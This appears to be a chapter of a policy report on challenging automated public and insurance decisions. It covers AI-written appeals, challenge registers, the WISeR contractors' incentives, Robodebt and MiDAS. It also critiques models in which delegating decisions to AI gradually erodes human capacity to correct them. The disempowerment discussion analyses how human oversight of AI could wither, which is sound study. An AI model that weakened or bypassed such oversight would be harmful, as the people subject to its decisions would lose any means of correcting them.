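Writing an appeal used to take time and some skill, which is one reason so few people did it. AI tools now do much of the writing. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance turn a refusal letter into a draft appeal, and a general chatbot can do the same. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents this to *Time* readers as a way to fight back against insurers that use AI to refuse care. KFF expects AI to help doctors avoid the administrative errors that lead to refusals, but warns that federal oversight of these tools may be difficult.

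These tools should help most when a claimant has a good case but struggles to write a formal letter. They are less useful if she lacks the evidence that wins appeals, such as a doctor's report or a corrected record. A chatbot may also cite a medical study or policy clause that does not exist, which could damage an otherwise strong case. The tools do not help someone who doesn't open the refusal letter or is too ill to act on it.

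The main effect on reviewers could be a much larger workload. Patients with HealthCare.gov plans appealed about 263,000 of roughly 85 million refused in-network claims in 2024. If they appealed 5%, insurers would receive 4.25 million appeals, about 16 times the 2024 number. Public agencies can fall behind with far fewer cases. In October 2022, Britain had more than 90,000 benefit reconsiderations outstanding, and the government had added 470 decision-makers to deal with them.

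More appeals would also change the reversal rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongly refused people, suppose that 100 of them appeal, nobody else does, and 80 win. AI tools then lead 400 of the wrongly refused people to appeal, along with 400 people who were correctly refused. If 320 of the wrongly refused people win and nobody else does, the reversal rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the system corrects four times as many mistakes. A manager who looked only at the reversal rate might conclude that the agency's decisions had improved, or that most of the new appeals were a waste of time.

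The gain depends on reviewers having enough time to recognise a good case. If they had two hours for each of the original 100 appeals, they will have 15 minutes for each of the 800 unless the agency hires more reviewers. Making appeals harder to file would reduce the number, but mostly by deterring people who have no help. The agency could instead use a short form where people state which fact or record is wrong and what would prove it. A reviewer can check Joan's claim about her son in a few minutes, whereas a five-page letter full of legal phrases takes longer to read and may add nothing.

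Institutions are also beginning to use AI to help decide appeals. In 2024, Gizmodo reported that Nevada planned to have a Google system analyze transcripts of unemployment benefit hearings and recommend a decision to a human referee. An official said it could cut the time needed to write some rulings from several hours to five minutes. But the referee would be in much the same position as Joan's caseworker, with a proposed answer already in front of her. Reading the transcript closely enough to catch a mistake would take up much of the time saved.

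An appeal decided by AI also risks repeating the original error. If the second system uses the same outdated household record, or was trained on the agency's past refusals, it will probably reach the same decision, which will look like independent confirmation. Such an appeal would also lack the human intervention that the GDPR guarantees for many automated decisions. As with first decisions, it would be safer to have software grant the clear cases and a person decide the rest.

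Software can help reviewers without recommending who should win. The US Social Security Administration uses a tool called Insight to check draft disability rulings for possible mistakes, such as findings that contradict each other. An agency could also use software to group appeals by the data source they dispute. If 60 claimants object to the same household database in one month, staff can correct the database and reopen the other refusals that relied on it, including those of people who never appealed.

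## Keeping a public register of challenges

A public contestability register would let Joan find out whether other claimants had the same problem, and let a legislator check whether the agency went back and corrected their refusals. Without one, only the agency's staff can see when many claimants object to the same database.

Most public AI registers list systems, usually giving each tool's name, owner and purpose. A contestability register would list challenges instead. No complete working example is known, but parts of one exist. American health insurers publish how often they reverse refusals on appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires most of them to report how many complaints they receive about removed content, how long they take to answer and how many decisions they reverse. But these figures cover a whole company, so readers can't learn from them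 what caused the errors or whether anyone reopened similar cases.

### What an entry should contain

A public entry about Joan alone, with her illness and the date her son moved out, could identify her to her neighbours. The agency could instead publish totals for each type of decision and let an independent auditor see the individual cases. An invented entry for her agency might look like this:

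| Field | Entry for one year |
|---|---|
| System | Care need score, version 3, with its number in the government's list of AI systems |
| Decision type | Refusal of a weekly care payment, proposed by software and signed by a caseworker |
| Number of decisions | 50,000 claims, of which 20,000 refused |
| Challenges | 1,000 received: 800 decided, 100 waiting, 60 withdrawn, 40 settled |
| Time to answer | Median 34 days; oldest open case 210 days |
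| Reversals | 480 |
| Cause of error | Outdated household record 240; other wrong data 60; model misjudged correct data 60; caseworker's mistake 40; new evidence from the claimant 80 |
| Similar past cases | 3,000 unchallenged refusals used the same household database; agency reopened a random 300 and awarded 60 |
| Outside check | Independent panel decided a random 400 unchallenged refusals afresh and found 32 wrong |

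Joan could learn from this that an outdated household record caused half of the reversals, so she should ask to see that record first. A legislator could learn that the agency still has cases to review. It awarded the payment in 20% of the cases it reopened, which suggests that about 540 of the 2,700 it left closed were also wrongly refused. That is more than twice the number that appeals corrected for the same cause.

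The last row matters because the 60% reversal rate is a poor guide to errors among the 19,000 people who never objected. The panel found that 8% of the refusals in its sample were wrong, which implies about 1,520 wrongful refusals in that group. Appeals therefore corrected 480 of roughly 2,000 wrongful refusals, or 24%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 19% and 32%.

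The entry would not help Joan's neighbour, who objects to the cut-off itself. Her challenge would probably appear as one of the 320 that failed. A register should list objections to the rules separately, with the agency's reply.

The system's number in the first row lets people connect a challenge to a particular tool. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) recommends a shared identifier of this kind, because people need to be able to name the system they are complaining about. Joan's refusal letter would need to include the number, since she can't look up software she has never heard of.

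### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada's federal government released its first AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. They counted the entries by user, status and developer, then examined what the descriptions revealed about the software, the office procedures around it and the judgment left to staff.

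The listed fields include each system's purpose, data sources, supplier and results, but nothing on challenges. Many entries emphasize speed or a lighter workload. Few explain how staff learn to use a system or how they should check its output, and some describe error-prone tasks without mentioning that the software could be wrong. One border agency tool, Fuzzy Search, helps flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag.

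About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but this figure describes who operates them rather than who bears the consequences. Fuzzy Search, for example, is used by officers, but travellers face the extra questions. The software that scored Joan would also count as internal, because only caseworkers use it. The register also lists planned tools alongside working ones, with 44% of the systems still in development and only 39% in production.

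Counts like these are easier to check than the study's conclusions about human judgment. The first author did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with the other three, and they did not measure how often independent coders would have agreed. That is common in interpretive research, but another team might have drawn the line between "little" and "enough" detail differently. As Das and colleagues acknowledge, the study covers only the register, not the offices behind it. Staff may be trained even if an entry doesn't mention it, but a traveller who wants to contest a flag can't find out from the register how an officer was supposed to treat it.

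The register's completeness is hard to judge. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in it, but some of the others may have no AI to report. A stronger sign of a gap is that the register does not name Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. Das and colleagues could not establish whether the department had left Chinook out or described it differently, but in either case an applicant who searches for it by name will find nothing.

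### Counting systems in Britain and decisions in the EU

The UK government created a standard form for describing its algorithmic tools in 2021. Departments could choose whether to use it, and few did. Public Law Project, a legal charity, built its own list, *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), from whatever information it could find, often through freedom of information requests. The register listed 41 tools at its launch in February 2023 and 55 by October. *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent*, also from Public Law Project, compares those 55 tools with the only seven official records at the time, none of them from the Home Office or the benefits department.

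The government later made the records mandatory for central departments, and by April 2026 it had published 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. They include every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. This is a large improvement, but departments identify their own tools, and the commitment to publish records for those tools did not extend to the public bodies attached to departments. The independent list doesn't give the true total either. Public Law Project, the charity that runs it, describes it in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* as covering only a small part of what public authorities use.

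A better way to measure completeness is to start with the agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, as Australia's information regulator did. In October 2025 it searched the public material of 23 such agencies. Only four, or 17%, disclosed that they automated decisions, as IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. Some agencies may never have used their authority, so the disclosure rate among agencies that automate decisions could be higher. But a person with a refusal letter from one of the other 19 agencies would struggle to find out whether software had made the decision.

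The British form comes closer than Canada's to what a challenger needs. The guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) includes questions about how many decisions a tool makes, how people review them and how to appeal. Its fictional example is a council that uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The council counts how many allocations staff override and how many appeals succeed, but the sample record gives neither number. Requiring both figures in every record would be an easy first step towards a contestability register, and would alert agencies that can't supply them to a problem.

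The EU's content moderation database lists individual decisions rather than systems. Under the Digital Services Act, most platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content. The same level of detail would be valuable for decisions about benefits or loans, with names removed. But platforms write the statements themselves, so the database doesn't show decisions they failed to report. Das and colleagues cite research on inconsistent categories and limited explanation of context in such databases and registers. The database also doesn't link decisions to the results of later complaints, so readers can't tell which of the stated reasons turned out to be wrong.

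### Legitimacy laundering

Sahoo argues that a contestability register could make matters worse through what he calls "legitimacy laundering". An institution opens a formal channel for objections, and people see their challenges listed and apparently reviewed. They don't notice that the reviewers are AI systems and that almost no challenge succeeds. The institution looks more accountable and uses that reputation to hand more decisions to AI.

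He gives no empirical evidence for this, such as a register that has worked this way, a measured success rate or an institution that automated more because it had an objection channel. The argument is also separate from his model of how institutions lose the capacity to contest decisions.

The danger seems greatest when an institution publishes the number of challenges but not their results. An agency could truthfully say "We reviewed all 1,000 objections" and sound responsible even if every objection failed. If only 10 had succeeded and the agency had to publish that figure, the problem would be harder to miss. The agency could still claim that few challenges succeed because its first decisions are good.

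Evidence from North Carolina bears on part of Sahoo's argument. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and analysed 49 policy documents from 19 states. They found that North Carolina's rules for tracking its own AI systems were in effect, but its AI-specific measures for challenging and correcting decisions were only advisory. State agencies must notify people affected by AI, but the framework that requires this creates no enforceable individual right. Someone refused a benefit can use the ordinary appeal process but may never learn that AI played a part.

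Gaikwad and colleagues call the risk "legitimacy before protection". They say they have not shown it happening but, unlike Sahoo, they explain how to test for it. North Carolina's plan schedules a public feedback mechanism for December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefit decisions for March 2027 and a progress report for June 2027. The risk will look real if officials fail to meet these commitments in substance and cite their public dashboards as proof that people are protected, or as a reason to wait. If the disclosure reaches claimants and tells them how to appeal, it will seem more likely that the state was simply introducing the measures in sequence.

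Another concern is that it is easier for a government to keep a list than a duty that lets people interfere with its decisions. The US government has required agencies to keep inventories of their AI since 2020. In 2024 it added duties to notify people and let them opt out, but in April 2025 it removed both duties and kept the inventories.

Public trust is a poor measure of whether a register works. In March 2026, *Working in the open*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, reported an analysis of how well the official records increase understanding of the government's tools and trust in them. Better understanding would be useful, but trust could rise without any wrong decisions being corrected.

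### Figures that would expose a sham

The most revealing comparison is between the reversal rate and the error rate in an independent sample. Suppose 1,000 people challenge a refusal and 10 succeed, while outsiders find that 8% of unchallenged refusals are wrong. People who object should have at least as strong a case, on average, as people who don't, so a working challenge process should have reversed about 80 or more.

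Many weak AI-written appeals could make that assumption wrong, so the outsiders should also decide a random sample of failed challenges again from scratch. If they find 30 wrongful refusals among 200 failed challenges, the agency can't say those 30 failed because they were weak. The register should also show whether a person or software decided each challenge, and what share of first decisions took effect without human review. If Sahoo is right, this share will rise while very few challenges succeed. Publishing both figures for several years would let readers check this.

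A falling number of challenges, which Sahoo lists as a warning sign, can also mean that decisions have improved. If challenges halve while the sampled error rate stays at 8%, people have probably given up or can't find the form. The agency may have fixed a problem if the error rate halves too.

### How an agency could flatter its figures

An agency can reduce its published reversals by making decisions harder to challenge. If Joan's agency hides the form and challenges drop from 1,000 to 200, reversals might fall from 480 to 96 without any improvement in its decisions. The agency could then accurately announce an 80% fall in overturned refusals. Managers could get a similar result by recording phone calls like Joan's as "enquiries". The register should count a challenge whenever someone tells the agency, in any form, that a decision is wrong.

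Quiet settlements also distort the figures. Suppose the agency expects to lose 480 of 800 challenges. It pays 400 of those claimants before anyone rules on their cases and records their challenges as withdrawn. It then reverses 80 of the remaining 400, so the published reversal rate is 20% instead of 60%. The 400 claimants get their money, perhaps sooner than they would have, but nobody records what went wrong or looks for other people with the same faulty record. Any result better for the claimant than the original decision should count as a reversal, whatever the agency calls it, and a settlement should not keep the cause of the error secret.

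Given Joan's bill and her account of her son's move, the agency could record the cause as "new evidence from the claimant", which suggests nobody was at fault, or as an outdated record, which would oblige it to check other files. The tribunal should therefore choose the category when it decides the case. An agency that leaves difficult cases open can also report a short median response time for the ones it has answered, so the invented entry includes the age of the oldest open case.

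Outsiders can catch more of this if they don't have to rely on the agency's own summary. Computer Weekly's *Lord introduces bill to regulate public sector AI and automation* describes a bill that Lord Clement-Jones introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2024. The bill would have combined a register of systems with automatic logs and an independent service for resolving disputes. Bills from individual members rarely become law, but the combination is sensible because an auditor could get the number of refusals from the logs, and the dispute service would have its own count of the challenges that reached it.

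Neither source would include people who gave up after a phone call. To check for such omissions, an auditor could have 50 test claimants object by phone, letter and online form, then look for their objections in the register. If only 35 appear, the agency is probably leaving out a substantial share of real objections too.

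## Checking whether the decision-maker gains from errors

If 15 of 50 test objections never reach an agency's register, the cause might be careless record-keeping, but it might also be a financial incentive. An institution that keeps whatever it doesn't pay out gains from every wrongful refusal that stands. It usually also decides how many reviewers to hire and how long they can spend on each case, so its written safeguards can look sound yet achieve very little.

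### Paying contractors a share of what they refuse

Traditional Medicare, in which the US government pays directly for older and disabled people's care, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year test of a stricter approach, called WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a private technology company uses AI to help review doctors' requests.

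Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can request approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. The company's software helps check the request against Medicare's coverage rules. A clinician must confirm any refusal made on medical grounds, but the guide does not require a clinician to confirm approvals. This resembles the rule that software may approve but not refuse.

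The payment formula works against it. For each refusal that stands, the company receives

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area gets the treatment. The discount removes savings that Medicare's ordinary checks would have made anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for matters such as accuracy and speed. For a treatment with a benchmark of $8,000 and a discount of 5%, the company would earn:

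| Result | Payment to the company |
|---|---|
| It approves the request | $0 |
| It refuses, with a quality score of 85% or more | $1,900 |
| It refuses, with a score of 60% to 84% | $1,805 |
| It refuses, with a score below 60% | $1,710 |
| It refuses, but the doctor wins on resubmission within 120 days or on appeal | $0 |

The worst possible quality score cuts the company's payments by only 10%. If lower standards let it issue 20% more refusals that are not overturned, it would earn 8% more than before, even after that cut. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or expel the company, so the deterrent depends mostly on whether CMS uses those powers.

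Overturning a refusal takes away the company's payment but adds no fine. In the example, a wrongful refusal earns the company $1,900 if the doctor gives up and nothing if she persists. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that companies still have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they are paid only once per patient for a service and must cover the cost of every resubmission. This is a fair point about doctors who resubmit, but it gives the company no reason to avoid wrongly refusing those who don't.

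Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician, but they can't formally appeal until they have treated the patient and Medicare has refused to pay. Few patients could safely risk Medicare refusing to pay for an expensive implant.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026), a decision by the US government's audit office, contrasts this arrangement with the one for Medicare's ordinary contractors, which CMS pays according to the cost of their reviews. GAO concluded that WISeR effectively transfers authority over these claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that WISeR was only guidance and changed no coverage rules. GAO replied that a new decision-maker paid in a new way could change the results even under the same rules, though it was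 not yet clear how much.

CMS's own actuary warned in writing that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

### WISeR's first year

Much of what is known about the programme comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS in January for the contracts, accuracy tests and audits, and sued in March after receiving nothing. CMS released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced another 800 in October. The records include contracts, status reports and complaints, but EFF says important questions about the AI systems remain unanswered.

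Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. In Washington, the contractor Virtix Health approved only 47% of the requests it had decided by 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. Officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports. Low approval rates don't prove the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose services it already thought doctors overused, and many early requests may have lacked the right paperwork.

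CMS expects a decision within three days, but one request was pending for 83. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article by Hanson, describes warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and the company accepted full responsibility for the backlog. CMS learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, which the company blamed on technical problems and a short start-up period. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks. By September CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

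The delays were probably due more to a rushed launch than to the payment formula, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. Ohio's contractor told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which meant giving up its payments.

No overall figure for successful resubmissions or appeals appears to be public. Healthcare Dive reported that in June members of Congress asked CMS how many refusals its contractors had reversed after a doctor spoke to a clinician, and when it would release its audits.

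The best evidence on results is a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The letter compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Traditional Medicare patients in those states had 15.0% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected, and 19.5% fewer of the other targeted treatments. Hannah Neprash, who co-wrote the letter, pointed out that the data can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

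The government defends WISeR mainly by pointing to the clinician who must review every refusal, the unchanged coverage rules and its own audits. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said WISeR's purpose was "not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. CMS also argued in the Federal Register (2025) that requiring advance approval for regular ambulance trips had not harmed patients' care or their access to it. This suggests advance approval can work, but CMS itself describes how WISeR pays companies as novel, so the ambulance programme can't show whether that payment method is safe.

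### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, gave a government department a similar reason to overlook its mistakes. Unemployment benefits and similar payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by the number of fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a possible debt.

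Suppose a woman earned $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income was $20,800, so the scheme would assume she had earned $800 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above $100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of $350 a fortnight and a debt of $4,550, although she owed nothing.

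Officials had used averaging before, but staff had also contacted employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to do that work and disprove a debt that the department had not established. The department wrote to her about the difference and asked her to explain it online, often with payslips from several years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, it used the average.

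The scheme raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It later agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

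In July 2023, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the plan did not comply with the law, but the proposal sent to ministers for approval did not mention this. The government then counted the expected savings in its budget, so anyone who stopped the scheme would have created a gap in the public finances.

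Recipients could ask for an internal review and appeal to a tribunal, and some of them won. In 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher forum, where a public decision could have affected everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Despite the right of appeal and the outside watchdog, the department could lose individual cases without giving up the savings.

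Most of those savings never materialised. The commission put the scheme's cost at about A$971 million and its savings at about A$406 million. Robodebt's designers were responding to a forecast, and nobody had to compare it with the actual results until the harm was done.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and used it to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations that MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly across a three-month period, much as Robodebt spread them across a year. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden her wages. By their account, the system then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used, and gave her ten days to answer. If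 she did not reply, it could automatically find her guilty of fraud.

She would then owe the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could cost her $5,000. The agency could take the money from her wages or tax refund.

In 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
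|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated fraud findings found that 93% were wrong. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud had made honest errors, so they were not necessarily entitled to every payment. Findings with human involvement were wrong almost half the time, and their lower error rate may partly reflect different kinds of cases.

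The penalties went into a fund that the agency could use for its own administration. The fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. Because of this growth, the agency's finances gave no early sign that MiDAS was wrongly accusing tens of thousands of people, and the system looked like a success at catching fraud. The growth doesn't prove that anyone designed MiDAS to make false accusations.

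Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022, seven years after the first lawsuit, its highest court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

### When it pays to skip a review

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Take the home care refusals from the earlier sign-off example, where 2% are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors and each review costs $25. Assume that the $20,000 at stake in each case is also what the payer must spend if a reviewer restores the claim. A review then costs the payer an average of

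$25 + (2% × 50% × $20,000) = $225

In the sign-off test, that $200 was the benefit of a review, but for the payer it is an extra cost. A payer that cares only about money will skip the review unless the expected penalty is more than $225.

The expected penalty is the chance of detection, q, multiplied by the fine, F. Skipping therefore pays unless

F > $225 ÷ q

| Skipped reviews that someone detects | Fine needed for each one detected |
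|---|---|
| All | More than $225 |
| 1 in 10 | More than $2,250 |
| 1 in 100 | More than $22,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than $225,000 |

A payer that skipped 100,000 reviews would save $22.5 million. If outsiders detected 100 of them, fines of $50,000 each would total only $5 million. If they detected one in 100, the same fine would total $50 million, more than the payer saved. A modest fine with frequent random audits is also easier to defend than a very large fine on the few offenders who happen to be caught.

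Better reviewers make the problem worse, because the payer has to restore more claims. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors, the payer's average cost per review would rise to $385, and the fine needed at a detection rate of one in 1,000 would rise to $385,000. A payer that willingly pays for human sign-off may have found that its reviewers rarely disagree with the software.

WISeR's contractors keep a share of the savings instead of the whole amount, so their incentive is weaker. On a $20,000 treatment, a contractor could earn up to $5,000 by refusing. At the same error and catch rates, each careful review would cost it $25 plus $50 in lost payments. Its contract requires a clinician, so it can't openly skip the review, but it could give that clinician too many cases. An auditor couldn't tell a ten-second review from a ten-minute one without a record of how long the clinician had the file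 open.

Many managers and clinicians would refuse to act on this calculation, and lawsuits or bad publicity can cost more than a fine. But even with honest managers, an institution will probably cut review time a little each year if every budget round rewards lower spending and nobody measures wrongful refusals.

### Wrongful approvals cost money too

Doctors and suppliers also have financial incentives, since traditional Medicare generally pays them for each treatment. Skin substitutes are the clearest example of the risk. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024.

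KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of the total. Not all of this is fraud, because it includes bills with missing documents for care that patients may have needed. But a payer that approved everything would waste a lot of public money and might expose some patients to treatment they are better off without.

Outside pressure still matters more for wrongful refusals than for wrongful approvals, because the payer has little reason to look for wrongful refusals itself. If it wrongly approves a $20,000 claim, it loses that money, so it has its own reasons to look for such mistakes. If it wrongly refuses the claim, it keeps the money and the claimant bears the loss.

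Replacing software with people would not remove the incentive. Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches, and human staff were involved in Michigan's mistaken fraud findings. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. In WISeR, too, the payment formula may matter more than the AI. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* cites an anonymous engineer at a WISeR contractor, who said the technology worked much like the text-analysis software that insurers have used for decades.

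Software lets an institution act on its incentives much faster. Australia's welfare department went from examining about 20,000 income discrepancies a year to starting about 20,000 reviews a week. Software can also leave better evidence, since its logs may record every score, signature and reversal, but this helps only if someone who doesn't share in the savings can read the logs.

### Questions that reveal a conflict of interest

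Anyone judging a safeguard can ask these questions before studying the procedure itself:

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| What does the decision-maker earn if it approves this file, and what if it refuses? | It earns more by refusing, as WISeR's contractors do. |
| What does it lose when someone overturns a wrongful refusal? | Only the money it gained from that refusal. |
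| Who keeps the debts and penalties it collects? | The agency that decides who owes them, as in Michigan. |
| Has anyone already counted the savings? | They are in next year's budget, as Robodebt's were. |
| Who sets reviewers' caseloads and targets? | A manager whose own results depend on lower spending. |
| What happens to a reviewer who often restores claims? | She has to explain herself, while colleagues who approve every refusal do not. |
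| Who chooses the auditor and decides what to publish? | The institution under audit. |
| What does the institution do after it loses a case? | It pays that claimant and keeps using the same method on everyone else. |
| Who gains from an approval? | A doctor or supplier who also provides the main evidence that the treatment is necessary. |

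## Whether pressure to delegate wears every safeguard down

A legislature could remove a conflict of interest by no longer paying WISeR's contractors a share of what they refuse, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure that would remain. An organisation that lets AI decide can work faster and more cheaply than one that waits for people, so even managers who gain nothing from wrongful refusals may feel they have to cut human review. The long-term result could be gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence without any AI system suddenly seizing power. If this is right, sign-off, deliberation windows and registers that work well today could still become formalities.

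### From cheaper decisions to weaker citizens

The argument starts from the cost of human judgment, which looks slow and expensive once software makes a type of decision about as well as a person. Suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year and spend $25 reviewing each one. If one drops review, it saves $25 million and can lower its premiums. Customers can compare premiums much more easily than how carefully insurers read claims, so many will switch. The other insurer then has to drop review too or lose business, even if its managers think review is worthwhile.

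The rest of the argument is that an institution has less reason to treat people tolerably well when it needs them less. Companies need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes and run public services. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits, for example, would depend less on its citizens' work. Citizens could still vote, but they would lose much of their bargaining power between elections. These losses could also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that let them automate further.

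Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show how far an insurer can cut human judgment, but they don't prove that competitors forced it to. Competition can also protect human review when the decision-maker bears the losses from its own mistakes. A bank that stops checking loans and suffers more defaults has reason to bring its reviewers back.

The claim about power is more speculative. It implies that governments already find people who live on disability benefits easy to ignore, since they generally do little paid work and pay little income tax. Yet American welfare recipients won the right to a hearing before their payments stopped, and Congress later let disability claimants keep their payments during an appeal. Lawyers, judges and legislators helped them. If AI took over most of the work those helpers do, claimants might lose their most useful allies.

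Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, who may still have the right to decide, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Joan's agency could let software score every claim and still be able to reverse that decision, provided it has staff who can assess a claim without a score.

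### Sahoo's model of lost capacity

Sahoo tries to model how institutions lose such staff. He argues that AI systems designed to capture attention promote whatever is most upsetting, and officials respond by moving money and people to the latest crisis. Managers keep pulling analysts away from slower problems until the analysts leave. With fewer experts, the institution leaves more decisions to AI, and the remaining experts get less practice.

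He thinks procedural safeguards fail because they depend on the same people. Somebody has to maintain a register, auditors have to understand the software, and challengers need enough standing for officials to listen. The worry is reasonable, because an agency that has lost everyone who can assess a care claim unaided can't plant errors to test its reviewers or decide a sample of refusals again, since nobody there would know the right answers.

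To estimate how quickly this happens, he uses the equation

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − α·[unused])

| Term | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| C(t) | The institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year t | – |
| D | Delegation: the share of allocation decisions made without human deliberation, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| δ | Share of capacity lost each year at full delegation | 0.08 |
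| α | Extra share lost in a year when nobody uses the capacity | 0.09 |
| [unused] | 1 if the capacity goes unused that year, otherwise 0 | Varies |

Suppose an institution starts with a capacity of 100. If AI makes every decision and people never use their own judgment, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and falls to 47 after four years. If AI makes half the decisions and people stay in practice, capacity shrinks by 4% a year and takes about 17 years to fall to 50.

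In this model, the rate at which capacity declines depends heavily on practice, and also on how much is delegated. If AI made half the decisions, capacity would halve in 17 years if people stayed in practice, but in five years without any practice. If AI made only 10% of the decisions and people stayed in practice, it would take about 86 years to halve.

In a second formula, delegation rises as public outrage grows and capacity falls, so the decline in capacity speeds up. Sahoo argues that below a threshold, rebuilding capacity costs more than any institution would choose to spend. One of his figures shows an institution without safeguards reaching that point after about 18 years. Contestability registers and impact rules delay it to about 25 years, and separate, protected funding for long-term work delays it to about 38. Capacity recovers only under his full programme of institutional redesign.

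### Why the model can't settle the question

The equation has no term that lets capacity grow. Whenever there is any delegation, the number in brackets is below 1 and capacity falls. If delegation never drops below some level above zero, capacity approaches zero. Sahoo tried higher and lower rates of loss and reported that the end point stayed the same, but this was guaranteed because δ and α change only how fast capacity falls. Sahoo assumed the decline, so the model can't count as evidence for it.

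This equation can't produce the recovery under full redesign either, because even if nothing were delegated and everyone stayed in practice, capacity would only hold steady.

Real institutions hire and train people. Suppose full capacity is 1 and an agency restores a share g of its missing capacity each year:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − α·[unused]) + g × (1 − C(t))

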